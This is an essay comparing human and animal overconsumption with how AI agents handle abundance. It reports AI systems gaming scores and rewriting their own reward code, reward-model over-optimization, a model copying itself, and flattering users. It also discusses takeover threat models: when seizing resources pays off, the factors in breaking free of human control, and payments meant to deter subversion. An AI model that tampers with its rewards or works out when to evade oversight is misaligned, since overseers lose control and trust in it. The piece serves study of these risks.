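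Heyman takes Robins's veterans as evidence that even people addicted to heroin respond to circumstances. A defender of the disease model can reply that most of these men had a mild or short-lived form of addiction, and that the 12% who relapsed are more relevant to medicine. But the defender would have to measure severity independently of recovery, because otherwise anyone who recovers will count as a mild case.

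*Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* questions how Volkow and her colleagues can consider addiction compulsive when so many addicted people adjust their use to circumstances. The objection is persuasive if "compulsive" means that consequences make no difference. It is weaker against Heilig's account of compulsion, in which incentives still work but the drug has gained an abnormal advantage over other rewards.

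### Paying people not to use drugs

Clinics can change the alternatives to drug use. In contingency management, patients receive vouchers, prizes or money when a urine test shows that they have not used a drug. In a trial published in 1994, Stephen Higgins and colleagues assigned 40 adults dependent on cocaine to counselling with or without vouchers. Over 24 weeks, 75% of the voucher group completed treatment, compared with 40% of the others. The longest period of continuous abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks in the voucher group and 6.0 weeks in the other group.

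Later evidence supports the method. In 2021 Brandon Bentzley and colleagues combined 157 studies of treatments for cocaine addiction and found that only contingency management clearly increased the odds of a negative drug test. The same year, Meredith Ginley and colleagues pooled 23 trials that followed patients after the rewards ended, typically for about six months. Patients who had received rewards were 22% more likely to be abstinent than those given other treatments, so a modest benefit persisted.

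Payments for abstinence may also save lives. Lara Coughlin and colleagues reported in 2025 that US veterans who received such payments, known as contingency management, for stimulant addiction were about 40% less likely to die within a year than similar patients who did not. The study was not randomised, and patients who join such a programme may already be more motivated or stable.

Some patients abstain from cocaine when paid a few dollars, which is hard to explain if addicted people have no control over their use. The timing of the reward may matter as well as its size, since patients usually receive it soon after the test, much as the rats received sweet water soon after pressing. But many patients keep using even when they are paid to abstain. Heyman's theory can explain this if the payment is too small for them, and the disease model can explain it if their ability to respond to payment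 is impaired, so the trials do not show which is right.

### Phones and gambling machines

Phones are a useful comparison because no drug enters the body and access is nearly constant. In an experiment published in 2022, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 US adults who spent around two and a half hours a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. They paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from this use over about three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

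Other participants could set daily limits for themselves but received no reward for doing so. Over 12 weeks, they used these apps 22 minutes a day less than a comparison group. People content with their use would have no reason to restrict it, so Allcott and colleagues infer that many people wanted to use their phones less than they did. In their model, self-control problems account for 31% of use. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the direct results show both a habit and a response to a small price.

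In a 2025 trial, Noah Castelo and colleagues asked people to block mobile internet on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and use computers. Their average phone use fell from more than five hours a day to under three, and they reported better wellbeing. But they were volunteers who wanted to cut down, and many did not keep the block on for the full two weeks, so the results may not apply to people with the least control over their phone use.

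Satiation may never limit play on gambling machines, because winning money does not meet any bodily need. Each game lasts a few seconds, wins are unpredictable, and a player can bet again at once. Australia's Productivity Commission estimated in 2010 that about 15% of people who played the machines every week were problem gamblers, and that problem gamblers accounted for around 40% of spending on the machines.

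Two governments have created natural experiments by removing the machines. In 1994 a court ruling forced South Dakota to switch off its video lottery machines for about three months. Rand Carr and colleagues found that gambling-related inquiries to treatment centres fell from 68 a month to about 10 during the shutdown, then averaged 24 once the machines were back on. This is good evidence that access affects the demand for help, but other forms of gambling remained available and the study did not measure how much people gambled.

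Norway removed slot machines from public places in 2007. Ingeborg Lund surveyed gamblers before and after and found that they gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems, with no clear shift to other games. Such a ban might work less well now that people can play similar games on a phone.

### Who keeps using when alternatives are available

Access and alternatives explain much of the difference in addiction between places and periods, but people and animals in the same conditions still respond differently. In experiments by Cantin and colleagues, three of the rats that preferred cocaine kept choosing it when they were hungry, even though the alternative was sugar, which would have supplied the calories they needed. They readily drank the sweet water when it was the only option, so a dislike of sweetness does not explain their choice.

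In 2018 Eric Augier, Heilig and colleagues found a possible reason why a minority of rats chose alcohol over saccharin. These rats had less of a protein called GAT-3 in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. GAT-3 clears away GABA, a chemical that quiets nerve cells. When the researchers reduced GAT-3 in rats that had preferred saccharin, the rats began to choose alcohol. The researchers also found low levels of the protein in the amygdalas of people who had died with alcohol dependence. A difference in the brain can therefore change which reward an animal chooses, even when both are available for the same effort.

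Genes also contribute to addiction in people, accounting for roughly 40 to 70% of the variation in risk in twin studies, depending on the drug. But these percentages apply only to the conditions in which the twins lived. If nobody in a town could get heroin, nobody would be addicted to it, so genes would explain none of the variation in heroin addiction. Many soldiers who became addicted in Vietnam might never have learned they were vulnerable if they had stayed home.

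## Do limits trained into AI agents hold when conditions change?

Researchers can train an AI agent where something is scarce, then move it to a place where the same thing is plentiful and leave everything else unchanged. They can't run this kind of experiment on people, because nobody can raise the same soldier twice, once near cheap heroin and once far from it. Most such experiments on agents use reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that brought more reward.

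### Keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest parallel to a move from scarcity to plenty. An agent explored mazes containing keys and locked chests. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

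In the test mazes, the agent detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys could never open anything. The detour lowered its reward, because reward counted for less the later it came. Occasionally the agent tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held, and left the remaining chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe the over-collecting as routine but don't report how often it happened.

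Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. This differs from getting lost. To tell the two apart, researchers compared two explanations of an agent's path: that it was pursuing some goal, or that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. They tested this method on paths they had constructed in a simple grid. It gave paths that led efficiently to the wrong square a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered.

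Training never gave the key collector a limit. When chests outnumber keys, the last key is worth as much as the first, so collecting every key is the right policy, and the agent stopped only when the keys ran out. In the stopping rule, *b* was zero all along, but no one could have seen this from its behavior in the training mazes. A rat on a cafeteria diet differs because it has a working satiation signal, which rich food partly outweighs.

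CoinRun, another game from the same paper, gives an even simpler example of a limit that lay in the environment. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to run right, and it usually ignored coins placed elsewhere. Its run always ended at the wall in training, because the wall was solid and reaching the coin ended the level. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going all 114 times it got there. Looking inside the agent would not have helped much to predict this, because the part that estimated future reward gave the highest value to standing at the wall, which suggested that the agent would stop there.

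These agents were small networks, each trained on one game, and the work is several years old. It shows that the failure can occur, but not how often it occurs in current systems.

### How much plenty does training need to include?

The obvious remedy is to include the unusual conditions in training. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze game, however, agents kept heading for the corner where they had usually found cheese until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

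In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) returned to the keys and chests task. Ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent could open at most three chests in either, so a lower maximum could not explain a fall in reward. With standard training, the agent collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of its training mazes were rich in keys. In a simpler task, where a mouse had to follow cheese instead of the dish it usually lay on, the equivalent share was only about 1%.

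A small amount of training under abundance may not change an agent's behaviour, because standard training rewards average performance. Suppose an agent can score between 0 and 1 in each maze, and 1% of the mazes contain many keys. Even if it scores zero in all of those, its average falls by at most 0.01. If training usually ends within 0.02 of the best possible average, it can leave an agent with the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

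Their alternative trains on regret, the gap between the best possible score in a maze and the agent's own. If the best score in a key-rich maze is 0.9 and the agent scores 0.3, its regret is 0.6. A second program searches for mazes with high regret and feeds them back to the agent, so rare mazes that expose the wrong goal become common in training. In theory, an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum cannot do much worse than the best agent in any mixture of mazes, including one full of keys.

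The researchers' most flexible method requires knowing the best possible score in each maze. When they calculated that score with a separate algorithm, the method worked at every proportion of key-rich mazes they tried above zero. When it had to use the highest score the agent had ever achieved in a maze instead, it did worse on keys and chests than standard training. An agent seldom does well by luck in a maze with few chests, so the program treated the agent's consistently poor scores as the best anyone could do. The method also requires designers to create the unusual conditions and reward the right behaviour in them, which is easy for surplus keys but harder for a degree of wealth or influence that no simulation represents faithfully.

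What an agent learns from ambiguous training can also depend on chance. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* followed this up with more than 1,000 agents and found that changing only the random seed used in training could change the preference. Two agents with the same record of good behaviour may therefore behave differently when keys become plentiful.

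Language models complicate the question because they have already been trained on a great deal of text before they start a task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in similar grids. The agent always succeeded when it needed a key to unlock a door, but useless keys also influenced its behaviour, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games. In one test, it could choose between two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. Its preference for that route suggests that keys attract it, but because the route was no longer than the other, the preference doesn't suggest that the agent would keep collecting keys.

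### A reward that the agent can fill itself

The key collector had no internal reason to stop. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave an agent one by using a homeostatic reward of the kind Keramati and Gutkin define, which equals the fall in an internal need. The agent had three needs: seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each started at 0.5 and grew slowly. The total drive was the sum of their squares, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. In the main task, the agent also had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for a reward of nearly 1 if it finished quickly.

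The total reward from the needs cannot exceed 0.75, however long an episode lasts. As in Keramati and Gutkin's model, the intermediate drive values cancel when the rewards are added, so the total is the starting drive minus the final drive, which cannot fall below zero. The same cap holds when later rewards are discounted, as they were in training.

Metoyer then turned an unused action into a button that reset all three needs to zero. Pressing it is a form of reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by changing what the reward signal reads, without doing the task. The first press gives a reward of up to 0.75, but later presses add nothing overall. If each need grows by 1/160 a step, then 16 steps after a press each need has reached 0.1 and the drive is 0.03. The agent has lost 0.03 in reward over those steps, and the next press only restores that amount.

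Solving the task was therefore always worth more than pressing the button. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found that the best solutions returned at least 1.46 when the button was available, though they included one or two presses. Yet agents with the button learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, agents succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

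The agents had failed to learn the task rather than developed an unlimited appetite for the button, although their behaviour looks like addiction. Their choices stayed close to random. Metoyer measured randomness as entropy, which has a maximum of 1.946 for seven possible actions, and the medians for agents with the button were between 1.84 and 1.94. An agent choosing at random would press the button in 14% of its steps. The trained agents pressed it in 6% to 27%, depending on the settings, and they pressed it less often than chance when the needs grew slowly.

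Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent that presses at random already keeps its needs low and collects almost the full 0.75. The frequent small rewards from pressing may then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. If this is right, the agents failed partly because their needs were so easy to satisfy.

Charging for each press restored the task. The table covers one setting of the main task, with 20 runs at each price.

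| Cost per press | Runs that learned the task | Share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops using the button once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. The change in the table also falls between 0.01 and 0.1. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep pressing at 0.1 and that only about 3 of 20 would learn the task. The penalty corresponds to acquisition cost, *c*, and a small one was enough to stop the pressing because presses after the first added so little.

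Agents without the button sometimes came closer to overconsumption, repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again because each pick-up relieved a need. No agent settled into this when needs grew by 1/160 a step, but 4 of 20 did at 1/60 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. At an even faster rate, these agents kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, so their total reward from the needs was negative. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats similarly starved while pressing for brain stimulation. In Metoyer's second task, repeated pick-ups appeared early in training and had almost disappeared by the end. They also did not persist in the first task when Metoyer turned off the rescaling of learning signals within each batch, so they depended on the learning method as well as the reward.

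Metoyer uses biology only as motivation and makes no claim about evolved or learned rewards. The experiments cover one learning algorithm in two small grid worlds. In these settings, a capped reward removes the incentive to keep taking more, but it does not ensure that an agent learns to do anything else.

### Limits described in a prompt

Researchers often write the limit into a language model's instructions. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, four text-only tasks. Each model did each task ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step the model saw the current state and its full history of actions and rewards, then replied with one or two numbers.

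| Task | What good behaviour required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One need | Keep a level near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two needs | Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both sometimes drove one level far past its target |
| Two stores | Build up both, with falling returns from each | Both tended to fill one and neglect the other |
| Renewable crop | Harvest steadily and leave enough to regrow | One model took too little and the other too much |

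The models' failures usually followed a period of good performance. In one run with two needs, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to target for about 40 steps, then raised one until it was more than 200 units too high. In another run, it increased its consumption by 5 units at nearly every step and finished almost 11,000 units above a target of 100. Near the end of that run, it consumed 320 units in one step, which earned it 320 points but lost it more than 106,000 for exceeding the target.

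The models lost far fewer points to these errors with two stores, but the errors could be just as persistent. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first store at every step from the eleventh on, until that store held 1,076 units and the other held 154. By the task's formula, the last ten units earned about 0.9 points, but they would have earned 6.3 in the other store. A one-sentence instruction to balance the two stores improved the models' performance but did not eliminate the failures.

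Pihlakas and Kuriakose aimed to describe the kinds of failure, so they do not give failure rates. Some runs succeeded throughout. Both models date from 2024, and the February 2026 revision of the paper added no newer ones, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The experiments also do not test whether a trained limit holds when conditions change, because nobody had trained these models to regulate the levels and conditions hardly changed during a run.

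Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider several explanations. The models may fall back on maximising one quantity, or they may continue the pattern of their recent answers. The second possibility fits the escalating run well. Its consumption rose from 15 to 20, 25, 30 and 35, an easy series to continue but an odd response to a penalty that was growing even faster. Researchers could test this by hiding past actions while still showing the current levels. If the overconsumption disappeared, that would suggest the model had been imitating its history rather than maximising.

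In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), Seungpil Lee and colleagues tested several language models on a slot machine. The models started with $100 and could stop at any time. Each bet had a 30% chance of returning three times the stake, so a dollar bet returned 90 cents on average and the best choice was not to play. With fixed bets of $10, the models almost never went bankrupt. When they could choose how much to bet, bankruptcy rates ranged from about 6% for GPT-4.1 mini to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models also made errors common among human gamblers, such as raising their bets to recover losses.

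Bankruptcy is an imperfect measure of whether a model fails to stop, because it also depends on bet size. A model that bets all $100 at once has a 70% chance of going bankrupt before it has chosen to keep playing, whereas a model limited to $10 bets must lose at least ten times. To isolate persistence, the researchers would need to compare how many rounds each model played at the same stake. Gambling also has no built-in point of satiation. Lee and colleagues found more bankruptcies when models could set their own targets for winnings, although a target could in principle have served as a limit.

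### Answers that exploit a reward model

Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they will prefer. Its predictions are most reliable for answers similar to those in the comparisons. Training pushes the language model toward whatever scores highest, which can include answers that people would dislike but that score above any good answer. This is called reward-model over-optimization, and it resembles a gull's attraction to an oversized egg. The overlap model is one explanation for why a learned response can keep getting stronger beyond the range of the examples that formed it.

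Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. Asking people to judge huge numbers of answers would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its judgements, then selected answers using a proxy and checked how the gold score changed. Animal experiments have no equivalent of the gold score, because nobody can directly measure what an egg is worth to a gull.

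One method was to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the proxy scored highest. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the original model's, and α and β depend on the proxy. For this method, d² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
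|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

At first, answers improve as the proxy score rises. Past a distance of 2.5, they get worse even though the proxy score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall in answer quality. Larger proxies trained on more comparisons delayed the decline.

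In this comparison, the language model is more like the cuckoo chick than the gull, because the chick benefits from a signal that another animal overvalues. Developers can respond as hosts sometimes do, by learning to reject the exaggerated signal. Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that combining several reward models and using a cautious estimate nearly eliminated the decline when they selected the best of many answers. In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline in methods that skip the reward model and train a language model directly on people's comparisons. The decline often appeared before the model had gone through the data once.

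Another remedy penalizes the language model for moving away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that point, so it acted mainly as a way of stopping training sooner. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed mathematically in 2024 that the penalty can fail altogether if the reward model occasionally makes extremely large errors, though the reward models they examined did not seem to do so.

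Other researchers have given the reward itself something like satiation. In 2023, Ted Moskovitz and colleagues combined several reward models and used constraints to stop training from pushing any of them past the point where it was useful. In 2025, Jiayi Fu and colleagues compared ways of reshaping rewards and concluded that a reward should be bounded, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. Their version resisted over-optimization through two full passes of training. Metoyer's agents failed with a bounded reward, but they could reach the maximum by pressing a button, while Fu and colleagues' models still had to write better answers to score well.

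Over-optimization makes each answer more exaggerated, but it does not make a model take more of anything. It happens during training, so the answers do not keep getting more extreme with use if developers leave the model unchanged. Over-optimization is therefore a good parallel to a supernormal stimulus, which raises *a*, but a poor one to an animal that keeps eating.

### Acting without permission and failing to stop

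AI agents now handle money, computing power and passwords, so it matters whether they take more than a task needs. Failing to stop, which means acquiring more of something after having enough, can look like acting without authorization, which means using something without permission. An agent can do one without the other. If it borrows a colleague's password to finish a report and then does nothing more, it has acted without authorization but stopped when it had enough. An agent that keeps buying printer paper after the office has plenty has failed to stop, even if it stays within its approved budget and breaks no rule about access.

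Most of the known cases of cheating belong to the first kind. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 tried to manipulate the scoring in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one case it altered the timer that measured how fast its program ran. Once a score reaches its maximum, more tampering cannot raise it, so this behaviour does not show that the model has an unlimited drive. Carson Denison and colleagues had found a rarer version in 2024. After training a model on tasks that it could game in milder ways, they gave it access to the code that set its reward. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, whereas a model without that training never did so in 100,000.

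*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) comes closer to the question of resources. In some of its tests, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. Copies might help it earn more, so the task could explain the behaviour without any separate desire to expand. The researchers did not specify how much money would be enough.

Business simulations have the same gap. In *Vending-Bench*, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine for long periods. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed through lack of competence, for example because it misread a delivery schedule and then got stuck in a loop. The task set no amount of money that counted as enough, so a model that kept earning forever would still have been following its instructions.

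A task can reveal a failure to stop only if a specific amount is enough to complete it. An experimenter could give an agent a job that requires four hours of computing time, offer it 4, 40 or 4,000 hours at no charge, and record how many it reserves. The agent should have permission to use all of them, so that reserving more breaks no rule. It should also know how long the job will take, because an uncertain agent has a good reason to keep a margin. If its reservations levelled off a little above four hours, its limit would have held as supply increased. If they grew in proportion to the offer, the earlier restraint would have come from scarcity, as it did with the keys.

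## Does human overconsumption tell us how AI agents would treat greater resources?

Researchers can offer an agent thousands of spare hours of computing time and see how many it reserves. They cannot safely hand it a large company or an electricity grid to find out whether it would stop at what its task required. Some writers on AI risk therefore reason from people, who went from scarcity to plenty without anyone planning it. Their reasoning has five steps:

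1. A limit on how much an animal or agent takes forms under particular conditions.
2. For human appetites, those conditions rarely included lasting abundance.
3. When abundance came, the limits partly failed.
4. AI training also includes few of the resources and powers that an agent may later have.
5. An agent's learned limits may therefore fail when it gets them.

The argument is about behaviour, so it doesn't assume that an agent feels hunger or understands what it is doing. When its best-known proponents, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, write that an AI "wants" something, they mean that it reliably steers towards some outcome and adapts to obstacles. They explain this in *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

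The conclusion is only that limits *may* fail. We already know from the agent that kept collecting useless keys that restraint learned under scarcity can disappear. Human overconsumption adds to this only if it helps us estimate how likely the same failure is in more capable agents, or how far it would go.

### Taste buds and ice cream

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use food to explain how a drive can stop serving its original purpose. People's ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition. Genes could more easily link a sweet taste to existing reward circuits than link those circuits to a concept of health. Sweetness was a good enough guide to nutrition then, but the tastiest foods people can now make are unhealthy.

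One view is that AI training resembles evolution because it strengthens whatever mechanism most easily produces good scores. For example, training often rewarded chatbots for flattering users, and the resulting habit can continue even when a user is at risk of psychosis.

They also argue that nobody could have predicted the results in detail. An alien who knew that people evolved to like sugar, fat and salt might expect them to crave bear fat with honey and salt flakes. A half-and-half mixture of fat and honey contains more than twice as much sugar and fat as ordinary ice cream, yet people buy ice cream. *And it was surprisingly good* reports that the real mixture tastes good, so the alien's guess was not absurd. Falk Lieder, in a January 2026 comment on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, thinks that people's modern tastes were predictable. This dispute matters little for the question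 of limits, because even the alien would have correctly predicted that people would crave foods rich in sugar, fat and salt.

None of these examples shows an unlimited appetite, since even people who love ice cream stop eating it. The claim that an AI would never have enough rests on a separate argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares make in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*. Nobody who can breathe normally stockpiles oxygen, but most people would accept more wealth if it were easy to get, so a person who wants both still has a use for more resources after getting enough oxygen. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have many different wants, and if even one were open-ended, the AI would have a use for all the remaining resources.

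Suppose an agent gets 10 points of value in total from the first 5 units of a resource and only 0.001 points from each unit after that. It looks almost completely satisfied at 5 units. But if another million units are free, taking them adds 1,000 points, which is 100 times the value of the first 5 units.

They add that even a limited goal can create endless uses for resources. An AI that wanted only to paint one car red could keep checking the colour and building defences against anyone who might paint it blue. How much this matters depends on the value of the resources each check uses. Suppose a finished job is worth 100 points, there is a 10% chance that it went wrong, and each check halves that chance. The first check adds 5 points on average, the next 2.5, and so on. If the resources for each check are worth 0.1 points, the agent stops after six checks. If they are worth 0.001 points,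 it stops after 13. A hundredfold fall in their value only about doubles the number of checks, and the agent continues forever only if they are worth nothing.

### When an agent creates its own abundance

The "sharp left turn" is Soares's hypothesis that an AI's abilities will at some point spread quickly to many new fields while its good behaviour fails to keep up. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the debate in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He thinks natural selection differs too much from AI training to be a close comparison, so he tells a story about a designer instead.

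In the story, a demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago to pass on their genes. She gives them a learning brain and built-in drives, such as a reward for sweet tastes that depends on hunger. She tests them in the Africa of that time, adjusts the design and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, Coca-Cola, video games and fentanyl. Ev stands for AI developers, and learning over a human lifetime stands for AI training.

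The story adds a cause of abundance that is missing from the five steps. Ev's other creatures usually surprise her because something outside them changes, such as the climate getting colder. People changed their own surroundings by having ideas, keeping those that worked and building on them. An agent that could do the same in any field would keep creating options that were absent from its training. Byrnes wrote that publicly available models did not yet do this to any significant degree, so his argument concerned later systems.

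People have also used inventions to restore limits. Byrnes mentions that people use Ozempic, a brand of semaglutide, to change a hunger drive they dislike. He thinks culture tends to drift towards products that stimulate built-in drives more directly, but that individuals often refuse them, as he himself doesn't want to take cocaine. New powers could therefore strengthen or weaken an agent's limits, and which happens may depend on whether the limit serves some other goal the agent has. A person takes semaglutide for health or appearance, but an agent that had stopped only because supplies ran out would have no reason to restore the old stopping point.

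Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace argue that Ev should be fairly pleased, since people still have children and have not died out. Byrnes replies that Ev is fictional, so anyone can decide what would please her. He claims only that she would be surprised. This claim supports the view that an agent's later behaviour is hard to predict, but not that it will be harmful.

Byrnes also considers whether developers could do better than Ev. He favours testing before release but doubts that it can give high confidence, because a test cannot include ideas the agent has not yet had. Supervision during use is a bigger difference between developers and Ev, since Ev was absent for 100,000 years, but it depends on people keeping up with what the agent discovers.

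### Is evolution a good model of AI training?

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution is a bad guide to AI because genes change far more slowly than brains learn. Natural selection changes a species' genes slightly once a generation, while each brain learns on its own and, at two updates a second, would make about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Nearly all of that learning would disappear at death unless culture preserved it. Developers, by contrast, mostly train one large model directly, and they can watch what it learns and intervene.

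Pope points out that nobody trained modern people in the ancestral environment and then moved them to a supermarket. A child today grows up with ice cream, eats it, finds it rewarding and learns to want more. The child is repeating what brought reward, so nothing has generalised badly. For an AI to develop excessive habits in the same way, it would have to take too much during training and be rewarded for it, which developers would have a chance to notice.

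Pope thinks learning within a lifetime is a better comparison, and some of the evidence on overconsumption concerns changes within a lifetime. Adult rats that had eaten chow overate when researchers gave them cafeteria food, so individuals can exceed their old limits when their surroundings change. But these rats kept learning from each new food. A model with fixed internal settings learns nothing permanent from the resources it takes, so it lacks one likely cause of the escalating intake in rats with long access to cocaine. An agent that kept training while it worked would be more like the rats.

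Pope goes further and says that if the mechanism behind the human case does not apply to AI, evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI development. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. The objection is fair, because two processes can differ in many ways and still share the feature that matters. In this case, neither natural selection nor AI training directly corrects responses to situations that never arise. Staddon uses this to explain why gulls still prefer giant eggs, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a similar result for AI agents when such situations are rare rather than absent. Their proof is a better reason for concern than the history of human diets, which serves mainly as an illustration.

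### Would one open-ended want decide what an agent does?

Even if an agent has a use for unlimited resources, it may not try to take them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that AI systems may have strange drives but disputes that this makes them as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. He lists what bears on an AI's decision to break free of human control:

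- how satisfied it is with its best permitted option;
- how averse it is to the methods it would have to use;
- how much it wants to avoid the consequences of failure;
- how much it wants the power it would gain, which he calls ambition.

An AI with an open-ended want has a reason to be ambitious, but other considerations can outweigh that reason. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume an AI so dominant that it would lose practically nothing by taking over. He also questions their premise that an AI will have many varied wants, since it might instead focus on something like reward.

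The agent that gets 10 points from its first 5 units can illustrate his reply. Suppose it can try to seize more units but loses its 10 points if it fails. If 1,000 extra units are at stake, success adds 1 point, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 91%. If a million are at stake, success adds 1,000 points, and a chance of about 1% is enough. The agent's wants are the same in both cases, but the risk of failure hardly deters it when the prize is large. Its good behaviour around modest resources would therefore be weak evidence of how it would treat vast ones.

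That result assumes that the agent weighs every action by its outcome. Carlsmith puts more hope in motivations that apply to the action itself. An agent with such motivations refuses any action that goes against its instructions, whatever it might gain. Unlike satiation, this limit does not depend on how much the agent already has, just as an honest customer does not steal bread whether he is hungry or full, and however much the bakery stocks.

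Such a limit has gaps too, because an agent pursuing a long-term goal may find a harmful route that its rules do not forbid. The rules also do not stop it from accumulating resources it has permission to take. Carlsmith acknowledges the tension between pursuing outcomes tenaciously and observing constraints, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power.

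He worries more about ambition that developers create on purpose than about ambition that arises by accident, because companies want agents that pursue goals over long periods. But a company may want results over several years without wanting an agent that plans for the entire future of the universe. If companies instruct their agents to keep making money, the agents' greed would come from following those instructions rather than from a failed limit.

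### Hunger as a reason for optimism

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same human drive. Evolution gave people a strong desire for food. This desire is not a moral motive, but it is now fairly cheap to satisfy and entirely compatible with being a good person. Almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to ensure that people can meet their basic needs honestly.

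Both lessons can be right, because one is about how much people eat and the other is about what they do to get food. People who eat too much cake have usually bought it. In Redwood Research's account, scarcity creates the danger and a reliable supply reduces it.

The proposal concerns cheaply satisfied preferences, which are wants that developers can fully meet at little cost, leaving an AI no reason to seek more. For example, an AI might want a grader to give its work a high score without caring whether the score affects the model that the company uses. Redwood Research suggests satisfying nearly all such preferences as long as developers do not catch the AI undermining human control. It adds that the policy must not make the AI more ambitious or significantly less useful.

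To choose a payment, developers would take a typical task and set a neutral outcome, such as no payment, that the AI would get if they caught it misbehaving. They would then look for a guaranteed payment that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of the cheap thing it wants most and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome. If the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the AI and its favourite is worth 100, the payment should be worth 99.

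Let *q* be the AI's estimate of the chance that developers will pay, and *p* its estimate of the chance that it could get its favourite outcome by subverting them. Cooperating is then worth 99*q* and subversion 100*p*, so subversion is worthwhile only if

p > 0.99q

| AI's estimate that developers will pay | Chance of success at which subversion becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99% |
| 90% | 89% |
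| 50% | 49.5% |
| 10% | 9.9% |

Redwood Research applies the idea to a story by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an AI called Alex cheats to get more reward. Developers punish Alex when they catch it, which teaches it to cheat without getting caught, and it eventually seizes control. If Alex were guaranteed nearly the maximum reward for each task, it would have little to gain from cheating.

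The scheme may also improve work that people cannot easily check. A hungry dog obeys a trainer who controls the food, but it is less attentive with a spilled bag of food nearby. An AI that can get a high score through shoddy work is in a similar position. If it already has its reward and also has some genuine wish to help, it may concentrate on the task.

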